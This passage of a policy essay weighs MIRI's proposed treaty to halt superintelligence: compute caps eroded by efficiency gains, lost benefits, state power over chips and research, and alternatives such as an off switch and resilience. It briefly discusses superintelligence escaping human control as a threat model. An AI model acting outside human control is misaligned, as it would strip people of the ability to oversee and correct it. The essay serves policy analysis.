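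The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training a model across many small clusters, and on more efficient AI chips. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish anything in the prohibited categories. Inspectors could interview researchers and monitor where they work to check compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

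The exemptions for narrow AI are fairly generous. Researchers could continue working on drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, and the treaty's technical body could allow training above the cap for medicine, self-driving cars or safety tests. But someone who thinks LLMs will level off far below superintelligence would lose better general-purpose models that she considers useful and safe.

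### Why a fixed cap weakens

A cap on computation limits what AI can do only as long as training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If a model used *k* times the cap, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, developers can match the model within the cap after *t* years, where

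*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

If methods improved by a factor of three each year, a model 20 times above the cap would come under it in about 2.7 years (ln 20 / ln 3). With a factor of six, it would take about 1.7 years.

| Starting point | Multiple of the cap | Gains of 3 times a year | Gains of 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Grok-3 | 460 | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |

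Suppose governments signed the treaty and training methods then became three times as efficient every year for ten years. A training run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP could then achieve what would have taken about 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP at the start, more than 100 times the computation xAI used for Grok-3. To keep the same limit on capabilities, governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 could do that much training in about five hours, and an ordinary home computer in a day or two.

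Methods would probably improve more slowly under a ban, because researchers often need large experiments to find out what works. Still, if superintelligence is far off, a cap on computation alone can't prevent it. Governments would have to keep tightening the cap until they were policing home computers, or slow the research.

MIRI would address this by restricting the research. Scher and colleagues make the same calculation and conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, since the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but can't see how a halt would work without such restrictions. The technical body would also test models trained within the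 limits and recommend lower limits if those models became too capable.

The United States and China would both have to agree to change the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Scher and colleagues think the need for agreement will protect the treaty from governments that want to relax it under short-term pressure. It would, but a cap that nobody changes gets weaker anyway, so a country that wanted a looser treaty would only have to block the next tightening.

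If LeCun and Sutton are right that human-level AI needs a different kind of system, the cap would hold back LLMs, which would not become superintelligent anyway, and might miss a more efficient system that could. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "would not be robust" if such a system succeeded. The treaty could also restrict other approaches, including brain-inspired AI, so it might cover LeCun's own laboratory.

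### Lost benefits

Persuasion's essay against a treaty argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. It mentions vaccines, as well as the dangers of asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation after supply chains or power grids collapse. Holding AI back might deprive people of the tools they need against those dangers.

MIRI can reply that narrow AI could help with most of them. A system that predicts asteroid paths doesn't need to be able to write poetry or run a company. But researchers increasingly use general-purpose models for scientific work, as the mathematical results of 2026 show, and nobody knows how much of the benefit narrow systems could provide.

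Whether a ban does more good than harm depends partly on how likely superintelligence is in the years when the ban applies. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence in a given year, and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. Halting development for that year would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, which is 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. By this measure, the halt would do more harm than good if better general-purpose AI would have saved more than 800,000 lives that year, beyond those that existing models and narrow AI could save.

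Now suppose the chance of superintelligence arriving is 2.8% each year, which puts the median arrival date about 24 years away. The expected deaths rise to about 22 million, more than a third of the world's annual deaths. It is hard to believe that one more year of AI progress would save that many people.

The calculation leaves out future generations and every benefit except saving lives. Including future generations would strengthen the case for a halt, while including the other benefits would weaken it. The calculation also assumes that people use the time to make superintelligence safer, since otherwise the halt only postpones the danger. Someone who is nearly certain that nobody will build a superintelligence for decades has good reason to object to the lost benefits, but someone who only has a late median estimate for its arrival has much less.

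### Power over AI

A government that knows where all the AI chips are and what AI researchers are working on could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

This reply works only if someone is likely to build such a system. If superintelligence is fifty years away, governments would get their new powers this decade, but the concentration of power feared by MIRI would still be remote.

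Countries other than the United States and China would have particular reason to worry. Either American or Chinese inspectors could block a medium-sized training run in India or France. A country that stayed outside the treaty would have trouble buying AI chips. One that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it left, members could attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence. A government might agree to all this to prevent extinction within ten years, but it would be much harder to persuade if the danger seemed unlikely to arrive before the 2070s.

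Kapoor and Narayanan argue more generally against such powers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson about hackers and biological weapons, but much of their argument applies to MIRI's treaty. They say controls on nuclear weapons were enormously expensive and worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the methods are widely known and rivals catch up within months. Governments would therefore keep needing stronger controls, such as licences for new models or limits on where researchers can go.

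MIRI thinks AI chips are the equivalent of uranium. The comparison is reasonable for training a more capable model, but poor for copying one that already exists. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could undermine the whole system of control. Scher and colleagues share this fear and want to restrict research because of it, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan see it as a reason not to rely on such controls.

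Both sides also cite the history of encryption software, which the United States treated as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for controlling research, while Kapoor and Narayanan cite it as a warning. The government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software, but courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. The controls did slow the spread of encryption for a while, which is some evidence that governments can hold back software, but their removal is also evidence that a restriction on something useful is hard to keep up for decades.

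### Whether the warnings backfired

In March 2026, Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AGI was imminent had sped up the race they wanted to slow. He wrote that by insisting LLMs were about to change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival. His main example is the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Amodei would not let the military use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, rejected those limits and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

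The quarrel shows that the Pentagon badly wanted the technology, but Hegseth could have learned without MIRI that it might be useful. The companies were already making enormous claims for their products, and hundreds of millions of people had tried ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It is very hard to tell how much slower the industry would have grown without them.

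Even if Marcus is right, his argument is mainly against saying that AGI is imminent. A ban that governments enforced would slow the companies no matter how much publicity they had received. Campaigners risk convincing people that AI is powerful without convincing them to support a ban, which seems to be roughly what Marcus thinks happened.

He also complains that dramatic predictions draw attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. That can happen, since politicians and journalists have limited time. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people who disagree about superintelligence already agree on transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the federal government has not acted. They suspect that the American government has become bad at ordinary policymaking. If so, talking less about superintelligence would not have been enough to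 get those measures passed.

Marcus doesn't conclude that people can relax, since he thinks even ten or twenty years is "not a lot".

### Credibility after a false alarm

Marcus also worries that people will ignore the warnings when real AGI arrives, as the villagers ignored the boy who cried wolf. Something like this happened on a small scale after GPT-5's disappointing release in August 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the same post, according to Fortune (2025), he called fears about job losses overhyped. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Garrison Lovely quoted both men in an MIT Technology Review article, the opening of which appears in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

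Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most had come to expect dangerous AI slightly later than they did a year before, and one, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time." They had not changed their minds about the danger. Stuart Russell said that the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought AGI would be a huge problem even if it only became possible sometime in the next 30 years.

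Russell is right that a disappointing chatbot doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe. But his defence works better for him than for people who stressed early dates. Kokotajlo was *AI 2027*'s lead author, so he has little reason to object if the public thinks the year was important.

The damage to the warnings' credibility didn't last long. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", a common attitude among Trump's officials then, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI that included a 30-day review period. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, thought the order was a mistake and called it a significant loss for Sacks's side. New models and their abilities seem to have mattered more than a single bad prediction did.

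Twenty years without a superintelligence would be a harder test, especially under a ban, because supporters would say the ban had worked and opponents would say there had never been any danger. The year 2000 computer bug led to a similar dispute. Programmers spent years fixing old software, little went wrong on 1 January, and people still argue about whether the work was necessary. The programmers had finished by then, but MIRI's treaty would have to survive a review conference every three years while its drawbacks were obvious and its benefits were impossible to see.

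### Designs that depend less on dates

People who expect superintelligence to be far off have options besides MIRI's treaty and doing nothing, and one comes from MIRI itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, develops the idea of an off switch, which *The Problem* also recommends. Barnett and Scher expect governments to need the switch because they consider a halt the most credible way to avoid extinction, but a government could build it before deciding whether to halt.

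Researchers still need to work out many of the details, such as which features the switch needs and what governments should do in an AI emergency. Under the draft treaty, governments would start by locating AI chips, tracking new ones, setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and developing mechanisms inside chips that let inspectors remotely check how people use the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions of those mechanisms would take two to five years to develop.

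An off switch would keep most of the benefits that a ban would lose, because companies could go on training larger models in the meantime. It would still involve monitoring, and somebody could misuse it. But having one already in place would make a quick treaty more realistic. The forecaster who ruled out superintelligence for ten years could safely wait five years to negotiate if a treaty then took three years, but not if it took ten.

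However, an unused off switch becomes less effective over time. Training methods keep improving, so a dangerous model needs fewer chips, and chips spread to more places. Scher and colleagues add that governments have to halt training before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model can already do AI research by itself, halting new training isn't enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people use it. A government that builds the switch therefore has to keep it up to date and decide in advance when to use it.

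The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a different proposal in October 2025. Its one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it.

The statement mentions no date, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 could sign it as easily as someone who expects it next year. It also sets no limit on computing power. But signatories may disagree about what they agreed to. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of what such a prohibition "could look like in practice", but a sceptic might have signed with a law in mind that left today's companies alone. The conditions for ending the prohibition are also vague. Scientists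 could argue for decades about whether they had reached a consensus, and the public might reject a superintelligence even if it was safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In their 2026 essay, they suggest paying people to find security flaws, using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against human criminals even if AI stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, something the American government does badly.

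Resilience is also the weakest of these designs if MIRI is right about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that some AI-enabled weapons will be much cheaper to use than to defend against, and that attackers may get ahead even where defence would eventually win. Good defences can protect a power grid from hackers, but perhaps not from an AI far more intelligent than the people defending it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control advanced AI without first giving it the right goals. If people can't, resilience would help with the early harms from AI but wouldn't protect them from the largest, a superintelligence outside their control.

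Someone confident that superintelligence is at least thirty years away could readily accept resilience. She could also sign the Future of Life Institute's statement if she thinks superintelligence would be dangerous and reads the prohibition narrowly. If she has some doubt about her forecast, the off switch makes sense too, because it sacrifices much less than a halt and reduces the harm if she is wrong. Her strongest objection would be that governments would be tempted to use their new powers for other purposes.

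MIRI's full treaty is much harder for her to accept. It would stop the AI she wants in order to prevent a disaster she doesn't expect for decades, and its cap would need repeated tightening long before then. Without changing her timeline for superintelligence, she could still support the treaty if she thought that governments would never build an off switch in time, or that the chips would soon be too widespread to track.
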